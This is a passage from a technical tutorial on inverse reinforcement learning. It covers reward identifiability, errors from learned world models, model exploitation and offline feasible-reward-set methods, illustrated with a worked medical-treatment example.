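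Cao and colleagues found that the original paper did not state precisely what conditions the actions must meet for this to work. In an environment with only one action, all the states may be linked, but the expert makes no choices, so we can learn nothing about the reward from the expert's behaviour. They extend the result to stochastic environments in which each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as possible next states.

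AIRL has a further problem in stochastic environments. Its score depends on which next state occurs, while log π(a|s) does not, so the two may be impossible to match. Kang, Zhan, Wu and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by replacing h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the mismatch, but it doesn't make the reward identifiable unless the actions have sufficiently different consequences.

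The state-only assumption is false in the treatment example, because one treatment is more unpleasant than the other. An analyst who made it would attribute the doctor's whole preference to the outcomes. Solving 0.9 × 0.2 × D = 0.8 gives a total difference in value between recovery and harm of D = 4.4, when it is really 10. The estimated reward would fit the observed choices perfectly, but at a risk of 0.5 it would predict 88% safe choices instead of 97%. The analyst could not detect the error from these data, because there is only one choice to explain. With more states and actions, a state-only reward usually has to satisfy many more equations than it has unknowns, so the data can reveal a false assumption.

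### The same expert under different conditions

Observing the same expert under different dynamics can separate immediate from future rewards without restricting the form of the reward. Suppose the record covers the doctor's decisions before and after a change in the drug that raised the risk of harm from 0.2 to 0.5, and that the doctor knew the risk both times. The log-odds of the safe treatment are

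x + 0.9 × p × D

where x is the immediate reward of the safe treatment minus that of the risky one. The observed log-odds of 0.8 and 3.5 have only one solution, x = −1 and D = 10. The shifted rewards no longer fit, because they predict 69% or 13% safe choices after the change.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for behaviour observed in two environments, whether it comes from one expert or from two experts with the same reward. The behaviour in each environment is consistent with a family of shaped rewards, and the true reward belongs to both families. If the rewards common to both families differ only by a constant, the true reward is identifiable up to a constant.

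Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, I the identity matrix, and n the number of states. For each action, they place I − γ₁T_a from the first environment beside I − γ₂T_a from the second, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix, which has 2n columns, has rank 2n − 1 (the number of independent columns). They tested this in a simulated grid of 100 cells with two experts whose moves were subject to different amounts of random error. The condition held, and they recovered the true reward up to a constant.

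The discount factor can vary instead of the dynamics. A second doctor with the same rewards but γ = 0.95 would have log-odds of −1 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.8, which also separates x from the badness of harm. But the analyst must know both discount factors, and Rust's bus data suggest that the analyst may not be able to estimate them from the record.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes over time without being affected by the agent's actions or the rest of the state. For example, a doctor choosing treatments may enjoy work more in summer. No treatment changes the season, so this part of the reward never influences the doctor's decisions.

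It is often possible to find the optimal policy in a new environment without identifying the reward. In a grid with an exogenous wind, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, but after observing four experts under different winds they could compute the optimal policy for a new wind distribution. They also studied a model of a firm's investment decisions with random changes in productivity. Identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, and observing two experts gave a matrix of rank 552. Any reward that fitted both experts still gave the optimal policy in a third, much more volatile environment. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

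The treatment example also fails the rank condition. Even with data at both levels of risk, the rank is 4 instead of 5, because adding the same amount to the rewards of both treatments changes no choices. Each patient is ill only once, so how unpleasant it is to be ill overall doesn't affect the choice of treatment. It would if recovered patients could relapse.

Two environments can satisfy the rank condition while being almost identical, which limits its usefulness in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example in which actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. The condition holds, but a reward with the opposite sign to the true one fits both experts almost perfectly and leads to poor decisions in a third environment.

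The same thing can happen with the doctor. Suppose the true value of D is 10 and the record contains 1,000 decisions at each level of risk. The standard error of D is about 0.7 when the risks are 0.2 and 0.5, but about 11 when they are 0.2 and 0.21. In the second case, the analyst could not even be sure that the doctor prefers recovery to harm.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle between the two families of shaped rewards. They prove that the recovered reward transfers better when this angle is larger. Their worst-case guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it requires an extremely close fit to the experts. In their gridworld tests, recovered rewards transferred better when the experts faced winds that differed more from each other.

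### Choosing which environments to observe

When demonstrations are expensive, it helps to collect them in the environments that reveal most about the reward. Amin and Singh studied what an experimenter can learn by choosing the environments in which to watch a strictly optimal agent with a state-only reward. If the experimenter can create any dynamics, a logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward up to scale and an additive constant. Such control over the dynamics is rarely possible outside a laboratory or a simulator.

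In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to recover a reward from a soft-optimal expert who can be observed in a fixed list of environments. Their algorithm first observes the expert in each environment. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it repeatedly selects the environment that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that the worst-case loss from using the recovered reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In environments not on the list, there may be an additional error that more demonstrations from the list cannot remove.

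One experiment used sets of ten randomly generated environments and 100 expert trajectories, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between all pairs of environments, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
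|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase of taking turns | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in a single environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly. More surprisingly, IRL in a single environment did worse than behaviour cloning. Its reward, whose shaping remained unresolved, transferred less well than a copy of the expert's actions.

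In another experiment, with 100 mazes, choosing mazes actively took 20 trajectories to match the result of taking them in turn with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where the expert's random wandering showed that all reachable cells had the same reward. All of these tests used small environments, and Villin and colleagues assumed that the reward was linear in known features and that they knew how random the expert was.

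An offline analyst cannot collect new demonstrations, but may be able to choose between existing records. Decisions from two hospitals with very different patients could be more informative about the reward than twice as many decisions from one hospital, provided the doctors share a reward.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

An analyst does not always need the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a reward as partially identifiable when the data narrow it to a set, and ask whether every reward in that set leads to the same answer to the analyst's question. If so, the ambiguity does not matter for that use.

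Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert pass this test for any decision in the original environment. Shaping changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the analyst can still compare policies and find one that is better than the expert's. In the treatment example, always choosing the safe treatment is best under both the true and the shifted rewards, and by the same margin.

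The test fails for questions about what the expert values, such as how bad the doctor thinks harm is. It also fails when the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.95, the true reward gives 94% safe choices, while the Φ = 10 reward still gives 69%. For new dynamics, the answer depends on how different they are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics. For example, if the risk rises only from 0.2 to 0.21, the true reward gives 71% safe choices and the shifted reward gives 69%.

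Skalse and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about transfer for rewards that also depend on the next state. Such a reward affects the expert's choices only through its average over each action's possible results. In the treatment example, if the risky treatment causes harm with probability 0.2, a penalty of 9 for each harm has the same average as a penalty of 1.8 for each prescription. If the probability is 0.5, the averages are 4.5 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, any set of averages can be produced by some reward that fits the expert perfectly. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action removes this extra ambiguity.

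*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that completely eliminating the ambiguity will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. Other kinds of evidence can still reduce it. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, provided the person making them errs with exactly the probabilities that the soft-optimal formula implies. A doctor who compared a month of harm with a month of nausea would add information that the treatment decisions alone do not contain. In the offline setting, such comparisons help only if someone has already recorded them.

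## How errors in the learned world model distort the reward

The calculations so far have used the true dynamics. An offline analyst has only a world model estimated from transition data, and errors in that model can distort the recovered reward even if the analyst knows exactly how often the expert takes each action.

### Fitting the world model

World models are also usually fitted by maximum likelihood, but to the environment's transitions rather than the expert's choices. The analyst chooses the model P̂ that maximises the sum of log P̂(s′|s,a) over all recorded triples of state, action and next state. With few states and actions, the solution is the observed frequency of each next state after each state and action, as in the earlier estimate of 0.2 from 40 harms among 200 patients.

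Counting transitions doesn't work for a robot, because its exact joint angles almost never repeat. Zeng and colleagues instead train an ensemble of neural networks, each independently. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The log-likelihood falls as the squared distance between the predicted mean and the observed next state grows, so training moves the mean towards the observed state. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of the model's reliability.

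In the treatment example, the doctor's own record contains only about 31 patients on the risky treatment. The true risk of harm is 0.2, so on average about six of them would be harmed, but there is an 11% chance that three or fewer would be. Three harms would give an estimated risk of 0.097, about half the true value, and raise the inferred penalty for harm from 10 to about 20.

Overestimating the risk distorts the reward less. If nine patients were harmed instead of six, the inferred penalty for harm would fall from 10 to 6.9. There is a 0.1% chance that no patients would be harmed. The estimated risk would then be zero, and no penalty for harm could explain why the doctor avoids the risky treatment. Transition data from other doctors' patients would help a lot. With 200 patients on the risky treatment, the chance of estimating half the true risk or less is about 1 in 10,000.

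### The likelihood under a wrong model

With a learned model, the values of later states no longer cancel completely in the log-likelihood. The positive term comes from Q_θ, which averages over the next states that the world model predicts. The negative term comes from the states that the expert really reached. At step t, this leaves

γ^(t+1) ( E_P̂[V_θ(s_{t+1})] − E_P[V_θ(s_{t+1})] )

where P is the true dynamics and V_θ is the soft value function calculated in the world model. Zeng and colleagues add up these remainders over time to get

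L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1−γ) · E_{d_E}[ Σ V_θ(s′) ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) ]

L̂(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t;θ) ] − E[V_θ(s_0)]

d_E denotes the expert's visitation frequencies under the true dynamics, and the sum inside the first expectation runs over next states s′. For simplicity, these formulas omit the uncertainty penalty that Zeng and colleagues include in the reward.

The method maximises the surrogate L̂ because it is easier to optimise than L. The gradient of L̂ has the same form as with known dynamics, except that the policy's trajectories are simulated in the world model. These trajectories start in the initial state, whereas the gradient of L would require simulating trajectories from every state in the expert's demonstrations. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that other methods that fit a model first and then hold it fixed have a similar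 gap, which grows with the model's error and with the estimated values.

The two objectives can favour very different rewards. Suppose the analyst takes the risk from a separate dataset, while the doctor's own patients face the true risk of 0.2. With unlimited demonstrations, the results are:

| Risk in the world model | Cost of harm, maximising L | Safe choices | Cost of harm, maximising L̂ | Safe choices |
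|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% | 5.7 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 69% | 10 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 69% | 8.7 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 69% | 7.5 | 84% |

When the modelled risk is 0.1, maximising the likelihood makes the penalty for harm too large, and maximising the surrogate makes it too small. The doctor's record contains 0.062 harms per patient, but a policy that made the same choices in the world model would cause only 0.031. Maximising the surrogate therefore reduces the penalty until the policy chooses the risky treatment 62% of the time and its harms reach 0.062. In effect, this treats the extra harms as a result of the doctor's preferences. If the modelled risk were below about 0.085, harm would even get a positive reward.

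The discrepancy disappears if the analyst estimates the risk from the doctor's own patients, because the same harms then enter both terms. Both objectives therefore give an inferred cost of about 20 after three harms in 31.

### How much transition data the guarantee requires

Zeng and colleagues bound the difference between the two objectives:

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ γC_v/(1−γ) · E_{d_E}[ ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ]

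The expression ‖P − P̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each next state. For the risky treatment, if the model estimates a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The constant C_v = (C_r + C_u + log|A|)/(1−γ) is an upper limit on the magnitude of any state's value, where C_r is the largest possible size of a reward, C_u is the largest possible penalty, and |A| is the number of actions. Replacing every value in the decomposition with C_v gives the bound.

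The bound depends only on the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transition data need to cover only those pairs, which could greatly reduce the amount of data needed. However, a soft-optimal expert takes every action with some positive probability, so in principle those pairs include every action in every reachable state. In practice, rarely visited pairs need less data because they have little weight in the average.

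Their Proposition 1 gives the number of samples needed for a finite problem. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits, S_E the set of states that the expert visits, and |Ω| and |S_E| their sizes. Suppose the data contain at least N independent samples of each pair in Ω. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error in the bound is at most ε if

N ≥ c² · |S_E| / ε² · ln(|Ω|/δ)

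where c = 1 + 1/√ln(|Ω|/δ). The total number of transitions is then at least |Ω| × N. The proof limits how far observed frequencies are likely to stray from true probabilities for a single pair, then adds up the chances of failure over all the pairs. Halving the permitted error requires four times as much data.

Theorem 1 concerns the reward that the analyst actually chooses. Let θ* maximise the likelihood L, and let θ̂ maximise the surrogate L̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at most ε if

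|Ω| · N ≥ 4γ²C_v²c² · |Ω| · |S_E| / ((1−γ)²ε²) · ln(|Ω|/δ)

The proof uses the earlier bound, which limits the difference between L and L̂ at both θ* and θ̂. Since θ̂ scores at least as well as θ* on the surrogate L̂, the loss in likelihood is at most twice the bound. Proposition 1 then gives the amount of data that makes this loss small enough.

C_v contains a factor of 1/(1−γ), so the requirement grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the requirement by about 18.

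The theorem's sample sizes are far too pessimistic to use in practice. The treatment example has three states and four state-action pairs, including one "wait" action each for recovered and harmed patients. With rewards of size at most 2, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the theorem requires about 2.7 billion transitions, but data from 200 patients on the risky treatment would keep the loss below 0.1 more than 99% of the time. The theorem is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem and the planning horizon.

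### A small loss in likelihood can hide a large error in the reward

Theorem 1 bounds the loss in likelihood but not the distance between the recovered reward and the true one. If the expert's policy is soft-optimal in the world model for some reward in the chosen family, the loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the expert's policy and the recovered one, divided by 1 − γ. A small loss therefore means the recovered policy is close to the expert's, which is what behaviour cloning aims for without inferring a reward. In the first row of the table, maximising L gives zero loss, yet the inferred penalty for harm is double the true one.

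Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the likelihood, so even perfect knowledge of the dynamics could not provide a bound on the squared error of the reward without further assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) nevertheless describes the guarantee as such a bound.

The theorem also leaves out the error from having few demonstrations, because L is an average over the expert's whole distribution of trajectories, as though the analyst had unlimited demonstrations. For the doctor's 100 patients, random variation in the choices gives the inferred cost of harm a standard error of about 1.2, even if the analyst knows the risk exactly. Estimating the risk from the 31 patients on the risky treatment, which is the source of error the theorem does cover, adds a standard error of about 3.6.

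A bound on rewards does exist, but it is a statement about the set of all rewards that fit. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that for every reward that fits the true problem, there is one that fits the estimated problem and differs from it at each state-action pair by at most

γ Σ |V(s′) ( P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) )|

plus a term for actions that the estimated policy takes and the expert never does. In the treatment example with a modelled risk of 0.1, this limit is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 for the risky treatment. A reward that reaches the limit keeps the cost of harm at 10 and gives the risky treatment an immediate reward of −0.9 instead of 0. An analyst who assumes that the treatment's immediate reward is 0 rules this reward out and gets a cost of 20 instead. The assumption that makes the reward identifiable also determines where the model's error ends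 up.

Errors in the recovered reward carry over when the analyst uses it in a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a function that determines the recovered reward into two parts. The first comes from the estimated dynamics, and equals the error in the predicted next states, weighted by their values and accumulated over future steps. The second is a fitting error, which arises when the solution does not exactly satisfy its own Bellman equation. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it passes both parts on to the new environment. Doing both together removes the direct effect of the fitting error, to a first approximation, but not the error in the dynamics.

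Hao and colleagues tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. With 2,500 expert episodes, solving the problems together reduced the squared error of the action values in the new environment from 5.4 to 3.2. But the resulting decisions barely improved, with the shortfall from the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

### Compounding error

Errors also build up within a single imagined trajectory, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If a model has a 1% chance of a wrong transition at each step, about 39% of its 50-step trajectories contain at least one. After a wrong transition, the model may be predicting from a state its training data do not cover, where its errors are larger.

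*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) measured how world model errors affect predicted rewards on a real robot arm that learned to push a block. The robot infers a reward from recorded demonstrations and uses its world model to plan seven steps ahead. Unlike an offline learner, it keeps acting and retraining the model on the results. The researchers took 99 episodes that the model had not been trained on, ran the model on the robot's recorded actions, and compared the predicted rewards with those for the states the robot actually reached. The typical error was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead and grew to 43% at seven steps. The same reward function scored both sets of states, so the growing error came from the predicted states.

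The model's predictions also depended only modestly on the robot's actions. Replacing the real action with a different plausible one increased the one-step error by about 9%. This could be a problem for IRL, which infers a reward by comparing the consequences of the actions available to the expert. If the model underestimates how much those consequences differ, the algorithm has to exaggerate the reward to explain the expert's choices.

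Despite these errors, the robot learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes, with an 82% success rate at the best checkpoints. Han and colleagues found that planning was important to this result, but say that the growing error limits how far ahead the plans are reliable. An offline method cannot correct its model by trying out a bad plan, and it may need to simulate trajectories much longer than seven steps to calculate the policy's visitation frequencies.

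### Model exploitation

Prediction errors do more harm when an algorithm optimises a policy inside the model, because optimisation can favour states and actions that appear good only because of those errors. This is called model exploitation. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a central concern in reinforcement learning with world models. Maximum-likelihood IRL is vulnerable to it because the inner level searches for the best policy inside the model for every candidate reward.

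Suppose a learned model of a maze wrongly includes a gap in a wall. A policy trained in the model will use the gap as a shortcut, but the expert never does, because the gap isn't there. If the analyst trusts the model, the expert's detour looks like a preference, and the algorithm may fit it by giving the squares beyond the gap a low reward. An agent that used this reward in another maze would avoid those squares for no reason. The expert almost never walks into the wall, so the error has almost no weight in Zeng and colleagues' bound. Data that cover the expert's behaviour may be enough to reproduce it, but inferring the reward behind it also requires knowing what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

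*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models of the dynamics exploitable if, for the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This happens in the treatment example. With a modelled risk of 0.1, always choosing the risky treatment appears to be worth −0.9 instead of −1.8, so it wrongly ranks above always choosing the safe one, which is worth −1.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If the policies under consideration include all stationary policies, any two models are exploitable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This remains true if we consider only policies that are close to optimal. But the result counts even tiny reversals, which may not matter in practice, so the paper also limits their size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ now be the largest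 value of ½‖P − P̂‖₁ for any state-action pair. The two models cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions if

1/(1−γ) < √(ε/δ)

The largest possible reversal is thus roughly δ/(1−γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 1, and the highest possible total reward is 10. If γ rises to 0.99, both are 100, so the bound is uninformative.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

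Most offline methods respond to exploitation by penalising or avoiding uncertain predictions. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct the model instead. Their method shows a person alternative imagined transitions and asks which is more physically realistic. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the model gives to an imagined segment σ, the method assumes that

Pr(person prefers σ₀ to σ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

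and adjusts the model to make the recorded answers most likely. It concentrates its questions on states where an ensemble of models disagrees. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which trajectory is better at solving a maze might choose one that passes through a wall.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained maze models on 500 transitions for each member of the ensemble, then corrected them with 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly:

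| Maze size | Before correction | Questions spread evenly | Questions where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The comparisons came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so accuracy could be lower with human answers. Training a model from scratch also took about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that from 1,000 real transitions. The tests measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether the corrected models produced better policies or more accurate inferred rewards.

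The method targets obvious errors that people can recognise without special training, such as objects passing through walls. It would be much less useful for the treatment example, because recovery and harm are both realistic outcomes of the risky treatment, and looking at individual imagined patients would not show whether the true risk is 10% or 20%.

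## What a fixed dataset leaves undetermined

More data reduces the errors described so far, but only for actions that appear in the data. Suppose the doctor in the treatment example always chooses the safe treatment, and the analyst has only this doctor's records. The records then contain no outcomes for the risky treatment, however many patients the doctor sees.

Even an analyst who knew that the risk of harm was 0.2 could not find the cost of harm by maximum likelihood. A higher cost always brings the predicted share of safe choices closer to 100%, so the likelihood has no maximum:

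| Total cost of harm | Predicted safe choices | Log-likelihood of 100 safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | −37 |
| 20 | 93% | −7.2 |
| 50 | 99.97% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 99.999996% | −0.000004 |

Gradient ascent would keep raising the cost in ever smaller steps, and the result would depend on when the algorithm stopped. The record does give a lower limit on the cost. A doctor with less than a 97% chance of choosing the safe treatment would choose it 100 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so the risk multiplied by the total cost of harm is probably at least 5. The cost is then at least 25 if the risk is 0.2, and at least 500 if the risk is 0.01.

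### The feasible reward set

An analyst can try to describe all the rewards that fit instead of choosing one. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues introduced the term "feasible reward set" for all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal without an entropy bonus. If the risk is 0.2 and the other rewards are known, the doctor's feasible set contains every total harm penalty from 5.6 upwards.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, write the rewards in this set as

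r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s,a)

where h is the time step, V can be any function of the state, and A is zero for the expert's actions and zero or more for all others. The terms in V are potential shaping. A is how much worse each rejected action is than the expert's, which can be any amount. The formula also contains an average over next states for every action, so the analyst needs to know where the rejected actions lead.

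### States the expert never visits

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, ask how much of the feasible set an analyst can learn from fixed data. They study episodes with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discounting, and mainly consider a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The analyst has the expert's demonstrations and, as transition data, a second set of trajectories from a "behavioural" policy that may try other actions.

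The older definition of the feasible set requires the expert's action to be the best one in every state, including states the expert never reaches. The demonstrations cannot show what the expert would do in those states, so a reward is certain to meet the definition only if all actions there are equally good, wherever they lead. The actions must then have the same immediate reward, because they could all lead to the same next state, and the possible next states must have the same value, because the actions could lead to different ones.

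Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the behavioural data miss at least one state at every step, only "almost-constant" rewards are certain to be feasible. Under such a reward, every state has the same value from the second step onwards, so a state of harm could never have a lower value than a state of recovery.

The new definition requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest expected total reward from the starting state. The expert's actions then have to be best only in states the expert reaches. An agent trained on such a reward in the same environment will also stay within those states, so its choices elsewhere don't matter. But they could matter if the dynamics change and take the agent to states the expert never reached.

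### Bracketing the feasible set

Even the new feasible set cannot be learned offline if the data leave out some actions. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with two environments, A and B. The first action leads to state 1 in both. The second action leads to state 1 in A and to state 2 in B. The expert and the behavioural policy always take the first action, so both environments produce identical data. A reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 makes the expert optimal in A but not in B. No algorithm can tell which environment produced the data, even with infinitely many trajectories.

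The 2024 paper therefore replaces the feasible set with two sets that can be learned. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable sets give tighter bounds.

For the doctor who always chooses the safe treatment, suppose the analyst knows that the risky treatment leads to either harm or recovery, but has no information about the risk. With recovery worth 0, three candidate rewards compare as follows:

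| Candidate | Safe treatment | Risky treatment | Total value of harm | Risks at which safe is best | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0.11 or more | No | Yes |
| Harm is minor | −1 | 0 | −1 | None | No | No |
| Harm doesn't matter | −1 | −1.8 | 0 | All | Yes | Yes |

The last candidate is the shifted reward from earlier, which is certain to fit the doctor's choices because it does not depend on the unknown risk. The true reward is only a possible fit, because it would not explain those choices if the risky drug were harmless.

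### IRLO and PIRLO

The first of their two algorithms, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), works as follows:

1. List the states that the expert reaches and the action taken in each.
2. Estimate the dynamics from the behavioural data by counting transitions.
3. For any state and action missing from the behavioural data, allow every possible next state.
4. For a candidate reward, work backwards from the last step to find the highest and lowest value each action could have.
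5. Put the reward in the inner set if the expert's actions are best even when the alternatives have their highest values, and in the outer set if they are best when the alternatives have their lowest values.

IRLO treats the estimated probabilities as exact wherever it has data, so chance variation can put a reward in the wrong set. Suppose 50 of 200 patients on the risky treatment are harmed, although the true risk is 0.2. IRLO would then classify any total cost above 4.4 as certainly feasible, when the true threshold is 5.6.

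PIRLO, the pessimistic version, prevents this by considering all dynamics within a margin of error around the estimate. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if it passes under all of them, and excludes a reward from the outer set only if it fails under all of them. With high probability, the estimated inner set then contains only feasible rewards and the estimated outer set contains every feasible reward, a property Lazzati and colleagues call inclusion monotonicity. If 40 of 200 patients are harmed, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the risk is 0.14 to 0.26. Total costs above 7.7 are then feasible, those below 4.4 are not, and those in between remain undecided.

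Testing a reward exactly against all these dynamics is computationally difficult. PIRLO simplifies the test by letting the expert's action and each alternative have different dynamics, whichever are least favourable to the conclusion. This widens the undecided region but preserves the guarantee.

Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of behavioural trajectories that IRLO needs is at most about

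H³ · Z · (S + ln(1/δ)) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy reaches, and S is the largest number of states that it reaches at any one step. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in an estimated set is then within a distance ε of one in the set being estimated, and vice versa. PIRLO needs up to

H⁶ · (S + ln(1/δ)) · ln(1/δ) / (ρ · ε²)

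additional trajectories, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy reaches any state and action on the expert's path. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this additional term by 64. Both algorithms also need enough data to see every reachable combination at least once. For example, it takes about 300 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing a state that occurs in 1% of them. Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could manage with less data.

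### Checking a proposed reward

PIRLO can also check a reward that a person or another algorithm has proposed. Lazzati and colleagues tried this with records of ten people driving in a highway simulator, which they simplified to 80 states. For each driver, they tested three rewards:

| Reward | Drivers for whom it is in the inner set | Drivers for whom it is in the outer set |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for actions the driver took | 10 | 10 |
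| Negative for a blocked right lane, a car ahead or changing lanes | 0 | 6 |
| The second reward with its signs reversed | 0 | 0 |

The check ruled out the absurd reward for every driver and the plausible one for four of them. It confirmed only the reward for copying the driver, and only after the researchers removed some samples that violated the algorithm's assumptions. Merging many situations into 80 states made the drivers look less consistent than they were, which may have affected the results.

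### Data from a deterministic expert alone

When the only data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Lazzati and colleagues call this limitation a "bitter lesson". The proof rests on the possibility that an untried action leads to the best possible next state. The expert's action cannot lead anywhere better, so it is certain to be optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high.

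This excludes any reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, as doctors often do. The remaining rewards favour whatever the expert did, so the method resembles behaviour cloning. Information about untried actions can solve the problem. If the analyst knows the outcome probabilities of one rejected action, and they differ from those of the expert's action, the inner set contains some reward under which the rejected action has the higher immediate reward. In the treatment example, learning that the risk is 0.2 brings the true reward into the inner set.

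Another option in the 2025 framework is to tolerate some error. The framework measures how far the expert's expected total reward falls short of the best possible under a candidate reward. A shortfall of zero means the reward is feasible. When the data leave some dynamics unknown, an algorithm called CATY-OFF-IRL estimates the smallest and largest shortfalls consistent with the data. Accepting rewards with a small worst-case shortfall allows some that the bitter lesson would exclude.

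In the treatment example, the true reward has a worst-case shortfall of 1, which occurs if the risky drug is harmless. A tolerance of 1 would admit the true reward, but also one with the same treatment rewards and no penalty for harm. The smallest possible shortfall distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for the true reward and 1 for the other.

### Other ways to estimate the set

Zhao and colleagues had already given an offline algorithm with guarantees, but for the older definition of the feasible set. For each choice of V and A in their formula, the algorithm estimates the reward from the data and then lowers the estimate where data are scarce. With high probability, no estimate exceeds the true reward for the same V and A. An agent that plans with the estimate will then do nearly as well as possible under the true reward, provided the data cover some near-optimal policy well.

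The number of trajectories required grows with H⁴S²C/ε² in the worst case, where S is now the total number of states and C measures how poorly the data cover the policy used for evaluation. If all the data come from the expert and the evaluation uses the expert's policy, C is 1 and H⁴ becomes H³. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning in this sense. However, the error is measured only on states and actions on the expert's path, so a small error is weak evidence about the rewards of actions the expert rejected. Lazzati and colleagues also object that the method cannot recover its target exactly from partial data, even with unlimited trajectories.

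Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, object that Zhao and colleagues' penalties give the estimated set of rewards a complicated shape, which makes it harder to select one. They instead describe the set with linear inequalities, using only the expert's data. Their algorithm sets the reward to zero for every state and action missing from the data. In the example of the doctor who always chooses the safe treatment, harm would then get the same reward as recovery if recovery is also worth zero.

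An analyst who needs a single reward must still choose one from the set. Lazzati and Metelli propose using its centroid, or average, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). In the treatment example with a known risk of 0.2, a simple average depends heavily on the highest cost the analyst allows, rising from 12.8 with a limit of 20 to 52.8 with a limit of 100.

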